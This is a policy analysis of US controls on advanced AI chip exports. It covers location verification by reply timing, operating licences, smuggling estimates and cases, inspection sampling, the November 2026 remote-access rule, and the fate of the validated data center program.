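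IAPS did not think the method would defeat a highly capable opponent. For example, an owner could use a private fiber line with little other traffic, which would make a chip seem closer than it was if the regulator had assumed ordinary internet delays. The regulator can avoid this by using the physical limit on signal speed, as the formula above does. Even that needs some caution, because radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through fiber. Allowing for that, a 10-millisecond reply places the chip within 1,500 kilometers.

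The owner could also disconnect the chip. A regulator would then suspect a problem in Riyadh but would not know where the chip had gone. To address this, the chip itself could time the exchange and slow down if the result does not show that it is outside a prohibited region. That would make the check much harder to ignore, but CNAS noted that the chip would need far stronger protection against tampering.

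### What was still missing in 2024

Much of the basic technology was already on sale. Nvidia's newest data center chips could check their own firmware, and its H100 could prove its identity to a remote computer. The newest chips also had counters for operations and data transfers, and RAND's researchers did not expect metering usage for a licence to slow the chips more than users already tolerated. But nobody had combined these features into a system for enforcing export controls.

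| | Operating licence | Location verification |
|---|---|---|
| Available on leading chips | Firmware checks and usage counters | A secret key that identifies the chip |
| Still needed | A hardened security module, an issuer, and ownership records | Software for timed replies, landmark servers, and ideally a register of chips |
| Protection against a hostile owner | Not adequate | Not adequate |
| Estimated work | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | "Near future", for less than $1 million (IAPS) |

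Tampering was the hardest problem. An owner with physical access to the chip can open its casing, interfere with the security module or measure its power use for clues to the secret key. According to CNAS, Nvidia considered "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of the H100's security features. If someone extracted the key, a cheap computer in Riyadh could sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, making the chip appear to be in Riyadh.

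CNAS proposed dealing with this in stages. Chipmakers could first use a firmware update to add an early form of operating licence to chips already due to ship to countries with a high risk of diversion. Next, they could make chips "tamper-evident", so that any attempt to tamper with them would leave a permanent mark. Full protection against tampering would come last.

The middle stage works only if someone occasionally inspects the chip. This stage would have suited the October 2024 program well, since its operators had already agreed to admit inspectors. An official visiting Riyadh could have checked the chips for marks as well as counting them, and timed replies could have covered the months between visits, but BIS did not propose this combination.

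CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for the technical work, mainly on resistance to tampering. If they had started in January 2024, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. CNAS wanted the White House to create a working group led by NIST to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with an instruction for Commerce to report on whether on-chip mechanisms for export control were feasible.

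The Future of Life Institute and a company called Mithril Security built a working demonstration of a different system, one for lending an AI model to an operator that the model's owner does not trust. The model runs inside a sealed area of the processor, where the hardware is meant to keep the operator from copying the weights. The owner can see how much computing the operator uses and can shut the model down.

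Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that this was not ready for use. It ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are too slow for the purpose, and it still needed fixes for some hardware attacks. But it shows that the case for hardware went beyond the problem of moved chips. With better protection, a chip might also guard model weights against the data center's own staff, which the facility-based approach tries to do with background checks and limits on data transfer.

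### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for almost all of the American chip industry's revenue, gave on-chip governance one paragraph in 21 pages of comments to BIS that January. It warned that buyers would avoid American chips because they were concerned about privacy or feared that the US government could monitor them. This mattered because the industry made more than 80% of its sales abroad. The association also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could track semiconductors with such mechanisms, given that companies ship more than one trillion a year.

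Advocates wanted to track only the most powerful chips, so the objection about the number of chips is weak. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than 2.5 million out of one trillion.

The fear of surveillance is a more serious objection. CNAS agreed that some designs would be unacceptable and cited the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data. It argued that a well-designed mechanism needs no back door. A regulator that times a chip's reply learns the chip's maximum distance, but not its precise address or what it is doing.

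That answer is good for location verification but less convincing for operating licences. CNAS said it was not proposing a way to shut chips down remotely at will, and that issuing a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. Those parties could still stop a chip from working by refusing to renew its licence.

The industry's concern about trust grew in 2025, after members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the proposal seems to have added to Chinese officials' doubts about Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that its products contained no "kill switches" or back doors. Transformer noted that locating a chip by timing its replies requires neither. It also described a worry that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei was then far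 behind in quality and scale. Advocates answer that broad export restrictions also drive buyers away, and that reliable tracking could make some of those restrictions unnecessary.

The chip industry questioned whether the technology would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

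The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the tracking bill, said in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

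Even if Foster is right that location reporting is feasible, the reports might not withstand an attack by a smuggler. Nvidia may well be able to make a chip report its rough location for an honest owner, but the industry could more fairly call the chip's resistance to attack untested.

Cost is a smaller obstacle, though estimates vary. IAPS wrote in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates are small compared with the billions of dollars that a leading AI data center costs.

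### Location software on existing chips

Developers have since demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google cloud servers, which suggests that regulators could rent many of the landmarks they need. The H100 was already on the market when BIS created the data center program, so this version of the mechanism did not require a new generation of chips.

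In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. According to the news site Parameter, it estimates a chip's location by measuring delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers, much as IAPS had proposed. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The service is optional, so it would do little about an owner who chose not to use it.

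Researchers were still working on the problem of stolen keys. In their 2026 paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key that signs its replies. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a stored number. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

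The government's position had also changed since Estevez's news conference. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore" using location verification to make sure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The plan did not require chipmakers to do anything.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make tracking compulsory. Representatives from both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on chips and computers in the 3A090 and 4A090 categories before export.

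The first version of the bill gave the industry 180 days after enactment to comply. Critics replied that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters said no redesign was necessary, because the key for signing replies was already in Nvidia's processors. IAPS estimated that a working system might take as little as six months.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that extended the deadline to one year. It also defined a chip security mechanism very broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce would choose which kind to require.

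Under that wording, Commerce could carry out the law without any on-chip mechanism by sending auditors to count chips, much as BIS had planned under the 2024 program. Rehman also objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so an operator might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The strictest option in the bill would require a chip to signal its location when it came online.

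The Act came close to passing in late 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the text could appear within days. On 5 December the Act was still not law, and the final wording could differ from the committee's version.

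The committee's requirement includes no equivalent of a renewable operating licence. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect.

### How much closer to ready?

Whether these mechanisms are workable depends on the mechanism and on how hard the chip's owner will try to defeat it.

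Location verification was reasonably close to ready by December 2026 for an operator that wanted to keep its approval. Such an operator would be unlikely to take chips apart to steal their keys, because a single inspection could expose the tampering and end its supply. The H100 demonstration also makes the 2024 assessment look too cautious on this point, since customers already had the necessary hardware. IAPS published its study two months after Estevez spoke and five months before BIS issued the data center rule. BIS could plausibly have asked a few approved data centers to test timed replies, but it had much less basis for requiring them on every exported chip, because nobody had yet run the system at scale.

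Estevez's caution is better justified when a smuggler with nothing to lose has the chip. O'Gara and colleagues listed robust protection against tampering as an open challenge in 2025, and Tee and Happel's work suggests that it remained one in 2026. A smuggler might also find it simpler to keep the chips offline, which location verification alone cannot prevent.

The operating licence could stop disconnected chips once their allowance ran out, but it had made the least visible progress. It was still a proposal for exported AI chips nearly three years after CNAS and RAND described it. This delay does not show that their technical estimates were wrong. CNAS's longer estimate runs to January 2028 and assumes a serious effort by leading chip firms, which neither BIS nor Congress had required.

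## Where the two approaches differ: moved chips and remote customers

A location check and a data center inspection can both reveal missing chips, but an inspector has to know which building to visit. A chip that reports its location can do so anywhere, as long as someone switches it on and connects it. The value of this advantage depends on where smuggled chips come from, and investigators and researchers had gathered a fair amount of evidence on that by December 2026.

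### How many chips reached China

Researchers have to estimate the scale of smuggling from court cases, press investigations and the resale market inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a single newer chip can count as more than two H100-equivalents. The middle estimate is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

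The research group reached this figure in two ways. It added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived in China, and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the amount each might sell. The methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both use some of the same press reports.

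The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI thought the share that is discovered could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, the lower figure implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one.

Earlier estimates overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips supplied 1% to 40% of China's computing power for training AI, with a middle estimate of 10%, and expected the share to grow after the US restricted legal sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. An analyst at the ChinaTalk newsletter estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimates aren't fully independent, since the ChinaTalk analyst started from a CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on CNAS's work.

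*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure measures electrical power, so it is hard to compare with the others, but it points to smuggling on a very large scale.

### Where the chips had been

The largest known case involves servers from the American company Super Micro. US authorities arrested its co-founder and two colleagues on 19 March 2026. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research group BISI, reports that the three are accused of diverting servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, faking documents, and using dummy equipment to pass audits. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and they trace $510 million worth to China.

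Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious but doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China.

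The evidence is stronger in a much smaller case involving a company called Hao Global. Based on a plea deal, Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s as believed to have reached China.

| Case | Chips involved | State of proof | Were they ever at a site approved under the 2024 program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000, by Epoch AI's estimate | Criminal charges | Nothing public suggests it |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 | Press investigation and official suspicion | No, if they went only to its Malaysian data centers |
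| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal | Nothing public suggests it |

The program did not cover the Megaspeed case because Malaysia and Singapore were not eligible countries. Taiwan, which was on the alleged Super Micro route, was also outside the program.

These cases therefore provide very little evidence of how well a vetted data center would keep its chips. They do show that any voluntary program is limited because smugglers have no reason to apply. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the front company couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying. An official who visited before shipment might have noticed the lack of space and uncovered the scheme, but nothing required the company to seek approval for a data center.

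Some chips may never pass through foreign data centers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. In one, universities and research institutions buy the chips directly.

A location requirement on every exported chip could have covered all of these routes. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 25 milliseconds. If the owner had said the chip was in Malaysia, repeated slow replies or a failure to reply would have been a reason to investigate.

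The requirement would have had to apply in countries to which chips could be exported without a licence, and someone would have had to follow up. Learning that 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, as in the Megaspeed count, is useful only if an official has the time and legal power to find out why.

### What a random inspection can find

Once officials know which site to visit, they can check a sample of the chips instead of counting every one. Suppose an operator in Riyadh has 10,000 chips on record and has secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%. An inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random from the record and asks to see those chips.

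The chance that the first chip is there is 9,800 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,799 in 9,999, and so on. The chance that all 100 are there is:

(9,800 ÷ 10,000) × (9,799 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,701 ÷ 9,901) ≈ 0.13

The inspector therefore has about an 87% chance of finding at least one gap. The odds depend heavily on how many chips the operator has sold:

| Missing from a record of 10,000 | Chance of finding a gap with 100 checks | With 300 checks |
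|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | 10% | 26% |
| 50 chips | 40% | 78% |
| 200 chips | 87% | More than 99% |
| 500 chips | 99% | More than 99% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 2% of 100,000 chips were missing, 100 random checks would still find at least one missing chip about 87% of the time. An agency with few inspectors can therefore test a very large data center in a day or two.

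The calculation assumes that the record is complete, that the inspector chooses the sample after arriving, that every chip on the record is equally likely to be selected, and that the inspector can tell the right chip from a substitute.

A gap doesn't prove a crime either, because chips fail and operators send them away for repair. If an honest operator had 100 of its 10,000 chips at a repair shop, the inspector would find a gap about 64% of the time. The inspector would then need repair records, and a dishonest operator could forge them.

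An operator could also defeat the check in several other ways. It could put false serial numbers on cheaper equipment, much as the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers. It could say that a customer's work was running on the missing machines and ask the inspector to come back later. It could also borrow the chips back from the buyer if it had enough warning of the inspection.

Or it could wait until the inspector had left, as happened with the 2,400 chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI appears to list the same order, which it attributes to a broker known as William. The order was large enough that Nvidia inspected the site.

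Hardware could help with some of this. An inspector could have each sampled chip sign a random number, as in location verification, rather than trust its label. That would expose most dummy equipment, unless someone had extracted the chips' secret keys.

### A registry of chips

CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (February 2024), two researchers' response to BIS's October 2023 rule, proposed a chip registry with random inspections that would extend beyond approved data centers. It also proposed grouping countries by their risk of diversion so officials could focus on the places smugglers were most likely to use.

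A registry would record who owned each chip. If every sale had to go into it, a front company that bought 10,000 chips would become their registered owner, and an inspector could ask to see any of them. The company could not avoid inspection by staying out of a voluntary program.

A chip registry would fall between the two approaches. Like an on-chip mechanism, it would apply to a chip wherever it went, but it would rely on people to report sales and look for the chips. It could also start with chips already on the market, since it would need serial numbers and a database but no new circuitry. The Chip Security Act would allow audits and inventories that resemble part of this idea.

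The main weakness is that a smuggler would not register the illegal sale. The last registered owner would have to explain the missing chips, but that owner might be a shell company that no longer existed. Officials would need to inspect new and unfamiliar buyers quickly, before the chips and the company disappeared.

The researchers also recognized that small numbers of chips can matter. Training the most advanced general-purpose models took thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, but tens or hundreds could be enough for a leading model in a specialized field such as predicting protein sequences. They called stopping Chinese buyers from getting so few "a highly difficult problem." Sampling wouldn't solve it, given the 10% chance of noticing ten missing chips.

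They thought buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025 if enforcement didn't change, but Epoch AI's middle estimate for that year is much higher, at 280,000. A registry would be more useful against smuggling on this scale, because a front company would have to account for thousands of missing chips at once.

### Why renting computing power was not an export

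None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI left these rentals out because US export controls generally allowed them, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists.

The legal position dated from the early years of cloud computing. In October 2008, a company asked whether export rules applied when it let customers run programs on its computers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that they did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

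However, a provider that sent controlled software or technical instructions to a customer was making an export. US persons also needed a licence if they knew their service would directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury Department sanctions could also apply.

Five years later, another company asked about customers who used software in the cloud without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) repeated the earlier reasoning. The customer sent data to a server and received the results, so this was not an export of software, though the bureau noted that it might still involve an export of technology.

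When BIS started restricting AI chips in 2022, it left a large gap. A Chinese AI developer that could not buy 2,000 H100s might still rent them in Malaysia. BIS's 2023 rule covered only Chinese-owned cloud companies.

### How a condition could reach the customer

A condition on the data center could fill the gap. BIS could decide whether the operator received the chips, so it didn't need to treat the rental as an export. In return for approval, the operator could promise not to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

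The 2009 opinion already allowed for this. The company had also asked about a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries from using exported computers, including over a network. The bureau answered that the access restrictions applied to computers exported under that exception, or under a licence with similar conditions, even when the owner used them to provide an unregulated service.

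The restrictions on access did not apply where a cloud drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which one a customer was using, which greatly weakened them for cloud companies. In 2024 BIS proposed limiting the total computing power an operator could sell, which would not require the operator to link a customer to a particular machine.

Suppose the Riyadh data center has 8,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to a company in Beijing. A location check would not detect this, because every chip would still be in Riyadh and reply on time. A condition on customers could prohibit the rental, and the operator's customer list might reveal it.

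That depends on the operator knowing who the customer is and telling the truth. A Chinese developer could rent the chips through a new company in Singapore, and the list would contain only the Singaporean company's name. The limit on high-speed connections between chips that BIS suggested in 2023 would still restrict that customer, but it would also restrict honest customers with large projects.

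### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 the government turned this kind of condition into a general rule. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a US executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

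Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, in any country, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2009 that "knowledge" under US export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier may need a licence even if it never received written confirmation.

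The threshold is fairly small. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the January 2025 rule would have required special protection for a model's weights. A customer could still use them to train a smaller model, adapt an existing one or answer many users' questions.

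According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, so operators cannot avoid it just by dividing the work between two buildings. If an operator's data centers in Riyadh and Jeddah each provided 500 H100s to Chinese companies, neither would exceed 12,000,000 TPP alone, but together they would provide about 15.8 million and would need a licence if they were linked.

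The licence requirement also covers changes after delivery. If a data center buys chips for Saudi customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese ones, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if they weren't involved in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

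BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling the same chips to a Chinese company. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat.

BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and chip exporters, which includes checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. For a Singaporean customer, for example, an operator would have to check the holding company and any parent in Beijing as well as the local address. The 2024 program asked applicants for a list of customers. The new duty also covers operators who never applied for special status, and they face the same difficulty in finding out who controls a company.

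*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the older exemption for cloud services but does not completely reverse it. Renting computing power is still not an export in itself. The government regulates it through the chips, much as it had proposed to do with conditions on approved data centers.

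The rule may also help with smuggling, because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can now attach security conditions to licences for data centers in those countries, which it could not do when most buyers there needed no licence. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

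### Criticisms of the rule

Some critics objected to how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce also issued the rule without first asking for public comment. The public has 60 days to respond, but the rule is already in force.

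Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on the size of the threshold and on how operators should add up computing power across linked sites. It also said BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier projects that Chinese companies had used remotely were "significant but contestable". An operator that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to dispute any suggestion that its past rentals were illegal.

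The threshold is also set in TPP, which measures speed, not the total amount of work. On a simple reading, an operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one day exceeds the limit, while one that rents out 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets about 320 times as much computing. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. Slow connections between the data centers would make it hard to train one large model, but the customer could easily run copies of a model it already had.

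The exemption for recommendation systems could be hard to police. A social media company in China might rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use some of them at night to train a language model. A location check would not detect this, and the data center's operator might not notice either unless it monitored how customers used the chips.

Suppliers seem to be going further than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers had told neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would cut off supply if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows rentals below the threshold and lets operators apply for a licence above it, but a seller may find it cheaper to refuse the business than to investigate every customer. These refusals make the rule more effective at keeping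 chips from Chinese companies, but they also cut off customers the government chose not to restrict.

A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. If Chinese companies can no longer rent chips abroad, some will probably offer more for smuggled ones. Restricting remote access could therefore make tracking the chips more important.

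Supporters of the rule focus more on the gap in the export controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said China had been exploiting weaknesses in the controls for years. Supporters have a strong argument on the narrow point that a customer can get the same computing power by renting a chip as by buying one. It is less certain that operators will be able to identify the customers the rule is meant to stop.

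### Risks and safeguards compared

The answers for on-chip mechanisms in this table assume that the government requires them on every exported AI chip and that the chip's owner has not defeated their tamper protection. No such requirement existed by December 2026.

| Risk | Conditions on an approved data center | On-chip mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| A front company buys chips and sends them to China | No effect if the company never needed approval | Location checks could reveal the move |
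| An approved operator secretly sells some of its chips | Inspections could find the gap, perhaps months later | Location checks could reveal it much sooner |
| A smuggler keeps the chips offline | Inspections could find them missing if they came from an approved site | Location checks would show only silence; an operating licence could eventually stop the chips |
| A Chinese company rents chips openly | The operator could refuse or limit the service | Location checks would show nothing wrong |
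| A Chinese company rents chips through a shell company | Customer checks might uncover the real owner | Location checks would show nothing wrong; a limit on connections could restrict the size of its project |
| An employee copies a model's weights | Staff checks, logs and limits on data transfer could help | Location checks would not help; a sealed area in the processor might |

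## Whether the conditions were applied and enforced

No data center is known to have received validated status under the October 2024 program. The large Gulf projects got their chips through individual licences, and little is public about how officials checked the conditions on those licences.

### The official list of approved companies

An approval would have been hard to keep secret, because suppliers could use the authorization only for companies on BIS's public list in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748.

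The 4 February 2025 version of the BIS list had eight companies. Seven were in China, including the local operations of AMD, Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one was in India. All eight had the older "General" status, so none was an approved data center.

The program was then only four months old, and an application could easily take that long. The evidence for the period after February 2025 is indirect. Microsoft, G42 and Humain were among the most likely candidates, and in late 2025 all three were still getting approval for chips through individual licences. With validated status, they would have had little need for those licences. An unnoticed approval is possible but unlikely.

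BIS promised to name the operators it approved, but not those it rejected or had not yet answered, so an empty list does not show that nobody applied.

A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, announced codes for reporting shipments to the two kinds of validated data center that BIS created in January 2025. An exporter would have entered C76 for an operator with universal status and C77 for one with national status.

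### How chip factories in China lost their status

No data center visibly joined the program while BIS was removing older members. BIS removed three companies in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced that it would remove the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix on 31 December. Unless BIS added someone in between, the list shrank from eleven names to five in about 13 months.

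Samsung and SK Hynix had been approved to receive almost anything covered by US export rules that they needed to make memory chips in China. The main exception was equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. BIS had last revised both companies' approvals in October 2023, less than two years before it decided to withdraw them.

The two-page rule that ended these approvals states that the End-User Review Committee "determined to remove" the companies, but it gives no reason and contains no allegation of a violation by any of them. BIS did not have to ask for comments first. The companies lost their status 120 days after the rule was published.

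This is a discouraging precedent for a data center operator. A company in Riyadh could follow every condition for years and still lose its status because policy changed in Washington, and a majority of the committee could remove that status. The company would keep its existing chips, but it could no longer count on the program for replacements and upgrades.

The precedent also makes the threat of revocation a weaker deterrent to cheating. If operators may lose their approval even when they follow the rules, they have less reason to spend heavily on compliance.

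Validated status was still valuable to a chip factory while it lasted. BIS expected the three removals to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. It estimated that filling them out would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour each, but this excludes the time companies spend waiting for an answer. The extra applications would also add about 2.5% to BIS's workload, based on the 40,000 licensing cases a year that Estevez cited in 2024.

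### Why no data center seems to have joined

A data center probably had less to gain than a chip factory from avoiding licence applications. A factory buys a wide range of machines, parts and materials from many suppliers, and the three companies that BIS removed would each need an average of more than 300 licences a year. A data center mostly places large orders for a few products, so if one licence can cover all the chips for a building, avoiding the next application is a modest benefit. The licences for G42 and Humain in November 2025 each covered tens of thousands of chips.

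This helps explain why operators used ordinary licences, but it does not prove they preferred them. They may have turned to licences because the program had stalled.

Timing is the best-supported explanation. The original terms were in place for 105 days before BIS published much more detailed standards on 15 January 2025. A new president took office five days later, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the new standards. A company that began preparing an application in October 2024 might have seen the requirements change before it could submit one. By the summer of 2025, it would have struggled to tell which version applied.

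There is little evidence that the duty to disclose customers put operators off, though it may have deterred some, especially cloud companies that had promised their customers confidentiality. G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements in return for their licences, so at least some likely applicants were willing to give BIS regular information about their business. It is not public whether that information included a full customer list.

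The need for a host-government assurance is a weaker explanation, at least for the UAE. It could have delayed an application in late 2024, but by May 2025 the UAE had reached its own AI agreement with the United States, and its companies still received chips through licences.

### Complaints about cost and delay

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 drew louder complaints than the program it amended. Morrison Foerster notes that the government abandoned enforcement of the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

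Gayed, who writes for investors, makes a free-market version of the objection, complaining that export controls force American companies to spend more and more proving that they follow rules "written by people who have never built a data center". He also argues that limits on computing power in more than 120 countries drove friendly governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. These are mainly objections to worldwide limits, and an operator could share them without objecting to guards or inspections.

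The 2024 program added some paperwork. According to Export Compliance Daily, suppliers shipping between foreign countries had to report their deliveries to validated data centers twice a year, compared with once a year under the general program. This reporting cost little compared with the advanced chips in a data center. The January 2025 standards would have been much more expensive to meet.

BIS answered that an operator would do the work up front and then receive chips without waiting for a licence each time. This is fairly persuasive on delay, because applicants in the Gulf had waited many months for decisions on individual licences. It is less persuasive on cost, because an operator had to pay for its security before it knew whether the committee would approve it, and the removals in China showed that approval might not last.

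### Few people to inspect data centers

No data center was approved, so BIS never carried out its planned inspections, and nobody knows how well they would have worked. The staffing figures Estevez gave in 2024 are not encouraging, since BIS had only 150 enforcement agents for all the exports it oversaw.

The United States has an export control officer in the UAE. If that officer needed three days for each data center visit, including preparation and a written report, a working year of 225 days would allow 75 visits. That is enough to see 25 sites three times each, with no time left for other work. The officer could count a sample of chips on that schedule, but tracing the owners of every suspicious customer would take much longer, and much of the evidence might be in another country.

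The November 2026 rule on remote access will add to BIS's work. BIS must now review licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, and *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports doubts that the government has the capacity to enforce the rule.

The rule gives BIS more frequent information than the 2024 program, under which validated data centers would have reported only every six months. Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned buyers in those countries must report every month, and Gayed says the first reporting cycle began on 1 December. But exporters know what they delivered and may know very little about what happened to it afterwards.

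### From non-enforcement to repeal

The January 2025 standards stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government said it would not enforce them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including the detailed data center standards |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it in the meantime |
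| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends a replacement rule to the White House for review |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House announces that BIS has withdrawn the replacement |
| 26 August 2026 | The data center standards are still in the Code of Federal Regulations |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The dates for the replacement come from *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows White House reviews. BIS had described its plan as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. The August date comes from *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile.

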